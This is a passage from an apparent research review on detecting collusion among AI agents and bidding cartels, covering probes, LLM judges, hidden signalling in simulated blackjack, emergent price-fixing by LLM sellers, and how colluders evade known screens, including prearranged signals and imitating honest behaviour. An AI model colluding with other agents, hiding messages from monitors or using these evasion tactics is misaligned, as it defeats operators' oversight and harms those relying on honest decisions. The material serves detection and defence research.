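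Votes have no price to protect, but an operator could give a flagged pair one vote between them. If both agents were honest and highly correlated, this would lose little information, because two votes with a correlation of 0.70 are worth only about 1.2 independent votes. If the operator chose pairs by similarity alone, though, the rule could reduce the votes of honest agents instead of colluders, because the most similar agents in Begin and colleagues' experiment were the honest ones.

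## How well has collusion among AI agents been detected in experiments?

In a test with 1,000 planted collusion attempts by committees of AI agents, the best detector caught 86% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. It used the language models' internal states and succeeded mostly by recognizing which agents had instructions to collude. Detectors that used only the agents' messages caught 10% to 25% of the same attempts. Several other experiments measured collusion without reporting a false-alarm rate, and none appears to have combined records from two or more mechanisms in one test.

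### Committees that argue and then vote

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues set up committees of four agents that discussed two options for three rounds and then voted. One committee had to decide which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the 100 runs, two members had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for the worse option. The researchers counted a run as collusive only if both members voted for the worse option and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 collusive runs and 50 honest ones.

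The researchers' detectors rely on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. The probe gives each agent a score. The researchers tried five ways of combining the four agents' internal data into one result, such as taking the highest score, or subtracting the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. The best methods separated collusive from honest runs almost perfectly for all four language models tested, on committees from fields left out of the training data.

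The researchers also tried these probes on tasks outside the training data. In the task most like a linked market, debate and vote, four stock analysts write recommendations and vote on which stock to favor. Two of them secretly hold the same stock. One praises it and the other criticizes the alternatives, so each argument is defensible by itself. The best method for each model ranked a collusive run above an honest one 99% of the time for two models and 92% for a third, while the fourth model produced no usable collusion. However, each figure comes from at most six collusive and six honest runs. The best method also differed between models, and for Qwen3-32B the five methods ranged from 32% to 99%, so an operator could easily have picked a bad one.

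Across all six unfamiliar kinds of task, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. There were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% rate allowed no false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

### Recognizing the instruction

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) reused the 50 committee scenarios to test what such probes detect. They ran 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 comparison runs with committees of three to eight agents, all using the small model Qwen3-14B. In some comparison runs, agents coordinated honestly in private. In others, agents received the same instruction to collude, plus a sentence saying that they had decided to refuse.

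Rose and colleagues had no such refusers. All their colluders had the instruction to collude and none of their honest agents did, so a probe could tell them apart just by detecting the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe the same way, it ranked colluders above refusers 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own probe, trained with refusers as honest examples, did so almost every time, but only 61% of the time after they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed. The probe might therefore miss a coalition that forms without instructions.

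Probes do seem able to detect an agent's own decision to collude, at least to some extent. The researchers gave another set of agents identical prompts, with no instruction to collude, and let each choose whether to join the coalition. A probe trained on those choices ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. The researchers also trained the collusive goal into some models, so that no prompt mentioned it, and the probes identified these agents almost perfectly. That result is harder to interpret because the probes may have detected other effects of the extra training.

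The table compares detectors on all 1,000 attempts, before anyone has voted.

| Detector | Record it uses | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model of public positions | Which option each agent supports in each round | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B as a judge | Public messages | 10% |
| Word-count classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as a judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on free choices | Internal states | 45% |
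| Probe trained on instructed agents | Internal states | 86% |

The first row is the closest to a test based on debate sides. The position model did poorly there because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the coalition's option before the vote. In a few of these attempts, the coalition also made no private deal and didn't vote for its option, which left little to detect. The position model did better, at 36%, in a second task where agents decided whether to approve flawed computer code. Three detectors that used the full messages did better than the position model on the committees, so the agents' wording evidently contained clues that their positions didn't.

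Votes looked far more informative, but mostly because Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder voted for the coalition's option. Honest agents seldom chose that option because the evidence favored the other one, so a rule that flagged any committee with a vote for it ranked successful attempts above honest runs 99% of the time. The rule also requires knowing what the coalition wants. In the code task, where honest agents sometimes approved the change too, the rule caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would probably do even worse on forecasting questions, where honest agents often disagree.

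### Innocent-looking messages

Rose and colleagues also tested colluders who hid their messages in ordinary conversation. In a simulated blackjack game, one player counted cards and signaled the count to a partner through table talk, and the partner adjusted its bets. Each pair invented its own code. The researchers ran 20 sessions with such a pair and 20 without.

| Judge reading the table talk | Collusive sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged |
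|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guidance | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no guidance | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown committee examples | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown card-counting examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The stronger judge was perfect only when it had seen examples of the scheme it was looking for. The probes were trained only on committees, and with the best method for each model they separated collusive sessions from honest ones almost perfectly. However, the colluders again had instructions that the honest players lacked, so the same doubt applies.

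The partner's bets also tracked the card count, with an average correlation of 0.42, while the other players' correlations were close to zero. The researchers used this correlation to check whether the scheme worked, but it could also be used to screen for collusion. Over eight hands, an honest player's correlation would exceed 0.7 less than 5% of the time, while the partner's exceeded 0.7 in 8 of the 20 collusive sessions. That is better than the unguided Qwen judge did, although checking all four players would raise the false-alarm rate for a session to roughly 10% to 15%.

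When nobody had instructed the agents to collude, the probes did much worse. In one test, pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault cut off part of it, so neither could check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway, which the researchers counted as collusion. Depending on the method, the probes ranked these rounds above honest ones between 49% and 73% of the time. Only two of the 229 rounds contained any mention of colluding. The researchers acknowledge that some of the agents may have shown poor judgment rather than colluded, so it isn't clear how much collusion there was to detect.

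Agents may not need a private channel to find partners. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents recognized each other through clues in public discussion, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these contacts.

### Talking about collusion and doing it

Nakamura and colleagues measured actions and messages separately in teams that scheduled hospital patients, divided up software tasks or arranged meetings. They calculated each agent's regret, or the reward it missed, with the other agents' choices held fixed. The coalition advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's average regret. If coalition members each missed 1 point and the others each missed 4, the advantage is 3. They also had GPT-5.4 rate the evidence of collusion in the messages from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, it agreed with a panel of human raters about as well as one human rater agreed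 with the others.

In the main experiment, two ordinary agents received a private channel but no instruction to collude. Across 19 language models, the channel raised the message rating by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It increased in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce an increase in nine or ten.

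When the researchers told the pair to maximize their joint reward, 15 models showed a higher coalition advantage and 15 showed a rise of at least one point in the message rating. Even then, the two measures were not significantly correlated across models. An analyst who looked only at messages could therefore worry most about different models than one who looked only at actions.

Agents running on Kimi K2 tried to collude but gained little, even when they chose their tasks first and had better options available. A message-based detector would flag such agents, while one based on actions would miss them.

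These figures are averages, not detection rates, and calculating the coalition advantage requires knowing who belongs to the coalition. The study also tested a monitor that read private messages and reported suspicious ones to the whole team. Over 40 paired runs with agents told to collude, the monitor reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The study reports no false-alarm rate for the monitor, which was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, so it would also flag two honest agents who agreed not to duplicate work.

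Sometimes agents' messages leave little doubt that they are colluding. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional message channel. The agents' only goal was to maximize profit over eight rounds, and the prompts didn't suggest coordinating. Agents still proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." OpenAI's o3 reviewed the game logs and rated how illegal the conduct looked out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

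Those percentages are how often the judge flagged collusion, and can't be read as detection rates. No games were known to be honest, so the judge's false-alarm rate is unknown. The agents were also told that risk checks were another system's job, and their prompts contained no rule against fixing prices. Agents that expected a penalty might have written less openly.

### Do differences between agents help?

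In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sellers that couldn't exchange messages. Two agents running on DeepSeek-R1, both told to value long-term profit, set prices about 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. Adding patient sellers first widened the gap, to 36% with three, then narrowed it to 11% with four and 3% with five.

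Pairing models of different sizes didn't prevent collusion. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still raised prices by 21%, with the larger leading and the smaller following. The researchers could measure collusion because they had designed the market and knew its competitive price, but they didn't test how well a detector would find it.

This gives operators of linked mechanisms a modest reason to use varied agents, which also tend to make less correlated errors when they are honest. But the main experiments didn't pair language models from different developers, and agents with a private channel could agree on a plan directly instead of inferring it from prices.

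### The missing experiment

Some of these studies collected more than one kind of record. Mohsin and Rahman scored votes, messages and internal states from the same committees, but with separate detectors. Nakamura and colleagues compared actions with messages but didn't combine them into a test. Researchers could adapt the ten-agent example to find out whether combining trades, votes and debate positions helps detect collusion.

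Each group would answer 200 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Each agent would give a sealed forecast for every question before receiving any secret instructions. The researchers could then count misreports instead of assuming that every agent told to collude did so.

In each colluding group, two to four agents would earn a bonus if the group's vote matched a secretly assigned answer on ten of the questions. Half of those answers should be yes and half no, so a detector can't succeed by looking for one answer. Some coalitions would trade on the truth and vote against it, some would trade at a loss to stay consistent with their votes, and others would have different members trade and vote falsely. The honest groups should include agents who share evidence in private, agents who refuse an instruction to collude, and agents who have read the same misleading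 document. Running every condition with a single base model and again with a mix of models would show how much honest dependence matters.

The researchers would then run the same joint test on trades, votes or debate sides alone, on each combination of two, and on all three. Each of these seven versions needs its own threshold, chosen so that 5% of honest groups trigger any flag. Setting the false-alarm rate for each correlation instead would be unfair, because versions that use more records would have more chances to flag an honest group. Ten agents produce 45 correlations from one record, 180 from two and 405 from three.

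The joint test might also do better just because three records contain three times as many actions as one. Testing votes alone on 600 questions would show whether the benefit comes from using different mechanisms.

A reasonable experiment would use 500 honest groups to set thresholds, another 500 to check them, and 200 colluding groups. The false-alarm rate would then be accurate to within about two percentage points. Because every version of the test examines the same groups, even moderate differences between versions would be detectable. Suppose the test with all three records caught 40 coalitions that the votes-only test missed, and missed 20 that the votes-only test caught. Their detection rates would differ by ten percentage points, and chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time.

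These 1,200 groups would take 7.2 million actions, which would cost $7,200 at a tenth of a cent each, not counting the extra 600-question runs. Nakamura and colleagues spent about $2,000 on theirs, so cost is probably not the main obstacle.

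## What happens to screens when colluders imitate honest behavior?

Colluders who behave like honest agents can pass a screen based on differences between the two. Economists have documented this in two construction markets. A Swiss cartel submitted bids that followed costs, much as honest bids would, and Japanese firms changed how they bid after learning that they had failed a test. Prices appear to have stayed high in both cases. In theory, though, a screen can still reduce the profits of a cartel that knows about it, as long as passing it costs the cartel something.

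### A cartel that ranked its bids by cost

Between January 1999 and March 2005, 17 construction firms in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged nearly every road contract. *Swimming in Dark Water* uses their written agreement to reconstruct how they did it. At weekly meetings, they assigned jobs mainly to firms with little work on hand, and favored nearby firms for smaller jobs. Every bidder had to calculate its bid in full. Cover bids had to be based on justifiable costs, and no two could be identical.

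As a result, costs predicted the whole order of the bids. Firms far from a site were less likely to submit the lowest bid, and when they lost, their bids tended to be higher than those of other losers. In the highway ring that Porter and Zona studied, by contrast, the ranks of the cover bids were unrelated to costs.

The researchers applied Bajari and Ye's two tests to every pair of bidders that had met in at least five tenders. The table gives the number of pairs that failed at the 5% level, with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

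| Period | Test | Pairs tested | Failed, uncorrected | Failed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Independence | 103 | 17 | 2 |
| Cartel | Exchangeability | 103 | 34 | 18 |
| After the cartel | Independence | 47 | 4 | 1 |
| After the cartel | Exchangeability | 26 | 14 | 10 |

All 103 pairs were colluding during the cartel, so a perfect test would have flagged every one. Even without the correction, 56 pairs passed both tests and only four failed both. The researchers rely on the uncorrected figures because they wanted to know how much collusion the tests could detect, and the correction makes it harder to detect.

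Some of the failures are also weak evidence of collusion. The exchangeability test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel ended (54%) than during it (33%), although the later period had only 40 tenders and many of its flags may be small-sample errors. In the independence test, 16 of the 17 flagged pairs had negative correlations. As in Bajari and Ye's study, this is partly an artifact of the regression, which alone pushes correlations down to about −0.2 when tenders average 5.8 bids.

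The researchers attribute the missed pairs to the cartel's imitation of competition. Small samples probably explain some of them too. About half the pairs had met in 20 tenders or fewer, and with 20 tenders a correlation is significant only if it is beyond about ±0.44. The firms adopted their rules in December 1998, and Bajari and Ye published in 2003, so the firms can't have designed the rules to beat these tests. Giving each job to the member with the lowest costs maximizes a cartel's total profit, so the firms had good reason to allocate jobs by cost even if nobody was checking.

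The cartel imitated the order of competitive bids but not their level. The researchers estimate that it raised prices by 45% to about 90%, depending on the method. Engineers' cost estimates didn't reveal this at the time, probably because the engineers based them on earlier bids from the same cartel. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids fell to roughly 30 percentage points below the estimates. Prices from another region would have been a better benchmark. Citing earlier work, the researchers also believe that simple screens of how bids are distributed would probably have caught the cartel.

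Among forecasters, the closest equivalent of the price level is accuracy on the questions that a coalition targets.

### Firms that learned they had failed a test

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024) told some firms in Japan that their bids looked collusive and observed how they responded. The firms were bidding for construction contracts from the infrastructure ministry, which picks the bidder with the highest ratio of quality points to price. The test for collusion compares the prices bid by narrow winners and narrow losers, which should be the same on average if firms compete. A ring may break this pattern when it chooses a low-quality firm to win, because its better-qualified members must then bid much higher prices to lose.

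The researchers tested a little over 4,000 firms and selected 240 whose bids looked clearly noncompetitive. They sorted these into 26 groups of firms that often bid together, and randomly chose half the groups to receive letters in February 2019. Each of the 107 letters explained the test and compared the firm's results with those of a company that the authorities had prosecuted for bid rigging. The other 133 firms received no letter.

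Before the letters, recipients that narrowly lost charged 2.0% more than the winners. Afterward the difference was 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the other firms, the difference fell from 1.9% to 1.4% and remained significant. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers recalculated the result for all 704 ways their design could have assigned the letters, and the real result was more extreme than about 95% of them. A second test, which compares the scores of bidders with nearly the same price, showed no significant effect. For the two tests together, 6.4% of assignments gave a more extreme result, so there is moderate evidence that the letters changed the firms' bidding.

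Kawai and Nakabayashi then looked for signs of real competition, which should have lowered prices or improved quality. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the reserve price, the secret maximum the ministry will pay, and the winners' quality didn't rise. But more losing firms bid above the reserve price, where they had no chance of winning. This would help a ring pass the test, which uses only bids that score close to the winner. The ministry gives bids above the reserve price the lowest quality score or none at all, so they no longer score close enough to be included.

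An earlier draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), contains another sign of continued collusion. Narrow winners had won less work in recent months than narrow losers, both before and after the letters, which suggests that the firms were still taking turns. The draft shows this only in graphs, without a significance test.

Concealment is the most plausible explanation, although the evidence is indirect. The researchers had no messages or confessions and can't rule out a small drop in prices. The letters also carried no penalty and attracted no publicity. Kawai and Nakabayashi contrast their result with two financial scandals, involving Nasdaq dealers and the LIBOR interest rate, in which suspicious behavior stopped soon after newspapers reported it.

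Passing this test may have made the firms easier to catch with another. Submitting a bid that cannot win is much like not bidding, a well-known warning sign of collusion. Still, the 2023 draft advises regulators to be cautious about sharing details of their tests when firms can hide the evidence cheaply.

### When a known screen still lowers profits

*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens if a cartel knows exactly which test it faces. In the model, the same firms bid in a series of auctions. On a fixed date, a regulator tests the most recent bids, and any firm that fails can expect a penalty.

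A badly chosen screen can make collusion easier. Suppose two firms have no costs and share a market with a maximum price of 1, so each expects to earn 0.50 per auction. Either firm could undercut the other slightly and earn almost 1, but competition would then eliminate all later profits. If a firm values each auction at 40% of the one before it, those later profits are worth 0.50 × (0.40 + 0.16 + …), or about 0.33. Undercutting gains the firm almost 0.50, which is more than the 0.33 it loses, so the cartel can't last.

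Suppose the regulator penalizes both firms if the price suddenly jumps or falls. Undercutting would start a price war and trigger the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm undercuts the other, and they can collude until the test date.

Ortner and colleagues avoid this problem with safe tests. A test is safe if a firm that always bids in its own best interest, given what its rivals do, is almost certain to pass once there are enough data, even if those rivals are colluding. A cartel member can then quit, compete and expect to pass, so the other members can't use the penalty as a threat. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the penalty equals the profit from 100 auctions, the expected penalty for a firm that quits is only a tenth of one auction's profit. The researchers prove that with enough data, safe tests create essentially no new opportunities for collusion and impose almost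 no cost on competitive firms.

Few cartels will fail a safe test if they know about it and the penalty is large. Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025), in an online appendix to the study, give an upper limit for the chance that a firm fails:

1 ÷ F + false-alarm rate,

where F is the penalty divided by the most the firm could possibly earn from then on, both in present value. With F at 50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit is 2.1%. A regulator that flags nobody therefore can't conclude that nobody is colluding.

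Passing a screen can still cost a cartel money. In the researchers' example, two firms again have no costs for the work itself, but each pays a fixed amount to prepare a bid, and the buyer cancels the auction if only one firm bids. Without a screen, the cartel does best if both firms always bid the maximum of 1 and the winner is chosen at random.

Suppose preparing a bid costs 0.04. The regulator flags a firm if its rival ties with it, or beats it by less than 0.01, in more than 30% of auctions. This test doesn't flag competing firms, because a competing firm that lost so narrowly so often would earn more by cutting its bids by 0.01. But colluding firms that want to pass the test can keep the winning bid above 0.99 in at most 60% of auctions, 30% for each firm. In the rest, the winning bid must be 0.99 or lower, so the average winning bid can be no higher than 0.996.

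A patient cartel could survive this and lose only about 0.4% of its revenue, but the same loss can break up a cartel that is barely stable. At a price of 1, each firm earns 0.46 per auction after preparation costs and could gain 0.50 by undercutting once. Collusion lasts only if the firms value each auction at least 52% as much as the one before. When the price falls, the fixed preparation cost takes up more of the revenue, so the profit from colluding shrinks proportionally more than the gain from undercutting. Firms at the 52% limit would then undercut. They can foresee this, so collusion also fails in the auctions before the monitoring period.

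A screen that firms know about can therefore flag nobody and still bring the cartel's profits close to zero. The proof requires a large penalty and a long monitoring period that follows many auctions, and it applies only to firms just patient enough to collude without a screen. A stricter screen would cost patient cartels more, but it might no longer be safe for honest firms.

Cartels can also respond by avoiding close bids altogether. Ortner and colleagues suggest this is one reason the Japanese city of Tsuchiura had so few close bids, though they acknowledge that a ring that coordinates its bids through a go-between could produce the same pattern. Cartels that avoid close bids fail the missing-bids test, which is also safe. A regulator can flag firms that fail either test, because a combination of safe tests is itself safe.

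Under Bajari and Ye's assumptions, a firm that bids alone should pass their independence test, because it can't match its bids to its rivals' private information. But it could fail their exchangeability test if two ring members followed opposite bidding rules. A third firm that left the ring couldn't match both, so it would fail whatever it did.

Even the independence test may be unreliable for AI agents that share a base model, because honest agents' errors are correlated. If the operator excludes flagged agents, a coalition could threaten to frame any member that quits by copying its votes. Sealed votes would make copying harder, but agents running on the same model might still guess each other's votes.

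Neither Ticino nor the Japanese experiment provides evidence that a known screen lowers prices. The Ticino firms gave up nothing by following costs, and the Japanese firms could pass by submitting even higher losing bids. A known screen is more likely to limit harm if passing it is expensive, for instance if colluders have to trade at a loss to match their false votes. An operator could test this by announcing the screen to a random half of its groups of agents and comparing the accuracy of their decisions. The number of flags would be a poor measure of success, because it could fall either because agents stopped colluding or because they hid it better.

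## Does joint data make coordinated misreporting easier or harder to detect?

Joint data make a coalition easier to detect if its members behave the same way whether or not anyone collects the data. But if members can see the data, they can use it to check that their partners are keeping the agreement, which makes the coalition more stable. The data also help the analyst less as the number of comparisons and innocent explanations grows.

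### How much evidence each question adds

If an analyst has a good test based on votes alone, adding data on trades and debate sides can't make the best available test worse, because the analyst can ignore the new data and run the old test. This may not hold if the coalition adapts, as the Japanese construction firms did after learning about the test used on them.

Relative entropy measures how much evidence the records contain. For every possible result x on one question, let H(x) be its probability if the agents are honest and C(x) its probability if they are colluding. The relative entropy is

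D = Σ H(x) × ln[H(x) ÷ C(x)].

The example below measures, in nats, how strongly the evidence from one question favors honesty over collusion, on average, when the agents are honest. Two honest agents each vote against the closing price on 10% of questions, independently of each other. Two colluders each do so at the same rate, but more often on the same questions.

| Result on one question | Honest | Colluding | ln(H ÷ C) | Contribution to D |
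|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote against the price | 1% | 5% | −1.61 | −0.016 |
| Only one does | 18% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.106 |
| Neither does | 81% | 85% | −0.05 | −0.039 |

The total is 0.051 nats per question. It is zero for either agent alone, because each votes against the price 10% of the time in both cases.

The same can happen with trades. Suppose A1's and A2's residuals each follow the same normal distribution whether or not the two collude, but collusion gives them a correlation ρ of 0.3. Separately, the two records provide no evidence. Together they provide

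D = ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ²) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²) = 0.099 − 0.047 = 0.052 nats per question.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test needs about 115 questions to catch 95% of such pairs, and a test on 58 questions would miss about a quarter of them. By Stein's lemma, a standard result, the best test's miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate eventually falls in proportion to about e^(−nD), where n is the number of questions. This expression is 5% at 58 questions, but it can't be used as the miss rate because the lemma gives only the long-run rate of decline.

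Weak collusion takes much more data to detect. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the weakest dependence that a pairwise test could detect shrank with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a correlation half as strong takes about four times as many questions.

Relative entropy adds up across independent sources. If A1 and A2's votes and debate sides each provided as much evidence as their trades, and all three were independent, D would triple and about 40 questions would be enough. But if both agents always argue for the side they vote for, the debate sides add no evidence beyond the votes. Joint data are most useful against a coalition that divides its work between mechanisms.

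### Limiting lies by linking decisions

An operator can also link questions to make lying less worthwhile. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two agents who choose between options a and b. Each agent prefers one option, either strongly or mildly, and all four possibilities are equally likely. The group wants a strong preference to outweigh a mild one. With only one decision, both agents will claim to feel strongly.

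If there are 200 such decisions, the operator can require each agent to report each of the four preferences exactly 50 times. An agent that exaggerates on a question it hardly cares about then has to understate its preference on one that matters more, so it does best by being as truthful as the quota allows. Real preferences rarely split into exactly 50 of each, so the quota does force a few lies. In this example it would force about ten per agent, or 5% of reports, and the share shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

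Individual quotas don't stop a coalition from coordinating its reports. If two independent agents each report a strong preference for a on 50 of 200 questions, they would both report it on about 12 or 13 of the same questions. Colluders could both report it on the same 50 questions without breaking either quota.

For groups of three or more, Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore add a joint check. The operator looks at what the other agents reported on the questions where one agent made a particular report. If the reports of some group of these agents differ too much from what independent, honest agents would produce, the operator replaces them with random ones. It picks the smallest such group, to avoid punishing honest agents together with the coalition. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the most any coalition member can gain by deviating shrinks to zero as the number of linked decisions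 grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected one of the bounds in the journal version but confirmed that the theorem holds.

This is the strongest theoretical result in favor of linking, but it concerns what a coalition can gain, not whether anyone will catch it. It also assumes that the operator knows how common each preference is and that agents' preferences are independent. Forecasters' beliefs are not independent, because they depend on the same facts. If yes and no are equally likely and two honest agents are each right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of questions instead of the 50% expected under independence, and the joint check could replace their honest reports with random ones. An operator could check residuals instead, but the proof wouldn't cover that version.

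### Contact in several markets

Using several mechanisms also gives colluders more ways to punish a partner who breaks the agreement. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied when firms that meet in several markets can sustain more collusion than firms that meet in one.

Suppose A1 and A2 help each other on every question with a false trade and a false vote. When one member makes a false trade, the other gains 0.20 and the trader loses 0.16, the earlier figure for an agent that believes the probability is 0.30 and trades to 0.70. A false vote also gains the other member 0.20, but the voter loses only 0.02, perhaps because of a small risk of a penalty. If one member breaks the agreement by acting honestly, the other stops helping for good.

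Let g be the benefit of a partner's help, c the cost of helping, and δ the value a member puts on each question relative to the one before. Cooperating earns g − c every time, while cheating earns g once. Cooperation is worthwhile if

(g − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ g, which simplifies to δ ≥ c ÷ g.

The threshold is 0.80 for false trades and 0.10 for false votes. If cheating in either mechanism ends cooperation in both, the members can add up the costs and benefits across the two mechanisms, so the threshold for doing both is 0.18 ÷ 0.40 = 0.45.

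| Value of δ | Mechanisms treated separately | Mechanisms linked |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | No collusion | No collusion |
| 0.10 to 0.45 | False votes only | No collusion |
| 0.45 to 0.80 | False votes only | False trades and false votes |
| 0.80 or more | False trades and false votes | False trades and false votes |

Linking therefore helps the coalition only when δ is in the middle range, and members with a lower δ do better by keeping their agreements separate. *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) derives the same four cases for two games when one offers a stronger temptation to cheat. If the temptations are the same, linking makes no difference. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) notes that Bernheim and Whinston call this their "irrelevance result". In the example, if false votes also cost 0.16, all three thresholds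 would be 0.80.

Linking can also spread the damage when members mistake bad luck for cheating. In Thomas's simplest example, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a drop in demand that the firms can't distinguish from secret price-cutting. If they treat the markets separately, collusion survives in an average of 1.5 markets. If a drop in either market ends collusion in both, the average is about 1.1. More sophisticated punishments can still make linking profitable, but only if each market's signals are noisy enough.

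Experimental evidence suggests that linking games has little effect on cooperation on average. Montez and colleagues had people play two repeated games at once, either with one partner or with a different partner in each game. Having the same partner didn't raise the average rate of cooperation, even when theory predicted it would. Players did link the games, which made them more likely to cooperate in both and also more likely to cooperate in neither.

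Evidence from real industries is more worrying. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* reports that the airlines it studied didn't cooperate on fares if they met on few routes, but coordinated almost perfectly if they met on many. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021), in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition*, write that most studies find higher prices where firms meet in more markets. But they estimated only a small potential effect for two companies that lead Israel's markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee. One likely reason is that consumers didn't favor one company's hummus and the other's coffee. If they had, each company would have had a reason to cooperate in the market where the other was tempted to cheat.

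A market and an unpaid vote offer very different temptations, so the condition under which linking them helps a coalition is easy to meet. Coalition members are in contact across mechanisms because they take part in several of them, so an operator that runs markets, votes and debates can't remove that contact by deleting its joint records.

### Who can see the linked record

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that detecting cheating is the central problem for any cartel, because a member who can secretly break the agreement will profit from doing so. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each secret price cut, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one of 100 cuts. When a government opens sealed bids in public and identifies every bidder, rivals know for certain whether a member has cut its price. Stigler called this "the ideal instrument for the detection of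 price-cutting" and predicted that collusion would work better against such buyers.

Publishing linked records would do the same for forecasters. In the ten-agent example, A1 can't see whether A2 cast the false vote it promised, because votes are sealed. If the operator later published every agent's trades, votes and arguments, A1 could check and retaliate if A2 had broken its promise. Secret ballots make vote buying harder because the buyer can't confirm how the seller voted.

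Sealing the ballots may not be enough. In *Quadratic Payments*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued that even voters themselves must be unable to prove how they voted (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *quadratic voting and collusion*). In small groups, the published tally can also reveal how someone voted. If A1 and A2 vote yes and the tally shows only two yes votes, they know that A3 broke its promise. Tallies reveal even more when votes have different weights. If four agents hold 1, 2, 4 and 8 votes, a total of 5 for yes can only have come from the agents with 1 and 4. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that publishing raw tallies in such systems often reveals individual choices, and they propose measuring privacy by how much it would cost to bribe voters.

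Voters also have to believe the ballot is secret. Ascencio and Chang (2024) argue in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* that politicians can weaken this belief just by offering to buy votes. A coalition leader might similarly bluff about having access to the logs.

However, more information doesn't always help a cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, point out that it helps members monitor each other and respond to market conditions, but also lets them see when cheating would be most profitable. Members of one graphite cartel passed around a calculator and secretly added their own sales, so each firm learned the total but not its rivals' figures. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, describe a bidding ring that, when it feared betrayal, hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers so they couldn't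 reliably undercut it.

In a prediction market, public prices give coalition members a reason to betray each other, because whoever corrects a false trade profits. A2 might undo A1's false trade and keep the profit instead of sharing it. So publishing trades can both help and hurt the coalition, while publishing ballots mostly helps it.

The obvious compromise is to let only the auditor see the linked record. In OECD slides on tender design, Pachnou (2026) notes that transparency in procurement makes detection and accountability easier, but publishing maximum contract prices can enable cartels. The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) recommend hiding bidders' identities from one another and avoiding public bid openings where possible. Under the guidelines, bidders should still tell the buyer who owns them and what ties they have to other bidders, and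 the buyer should keep any reference price unpublished but available to competition authorities and auditors.

A forecasting operator could likewise log everything under permanent identities and show the agents a new alias on every question. Colluders could still identify themselves to each other through a prearranged signal, such as moving the price to 0.713. If only the operator can see the permanent identities, outsiders can't check its accusations, so an independent auditor should probably have access too. Hiding identities won't break up a coalition of agents that all work for one owner, because they have no reason to betray each other.

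### More comparisons and more innocent explanations

The ideal test assumes the analyst knows exactly how honest and colluding agents behave, and which pair to examine. In practice, the analyst has to search for the pair. The table assumes the colluding pair has a correlation of 0.3. It tests only for positive correlations and uses the Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of any false alarm across all comparisons to 5%.

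| Search | Comparisons | Chance of missing the correlation with 200 questions | Questions needed for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known pair, one mechanism | 1 | 0.3% | About 115 |
| All pairs of ten agents, one mechanism | 45 | 10% | About 235 |
| All pairs of ten agents, three mechanisms | 405 | 25% | About 300 |
| All pairs of 1,000 agents, three mechanisms | 4.5 million | 89% | About 550 |

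Searching three mechanisms instead of one raises the miss rate from 10% to 25% if only one of the nine correlations contains any evidence. Using more questions solves this problem, and going from one comparison to 4.5 million requires only about five times as many questions.

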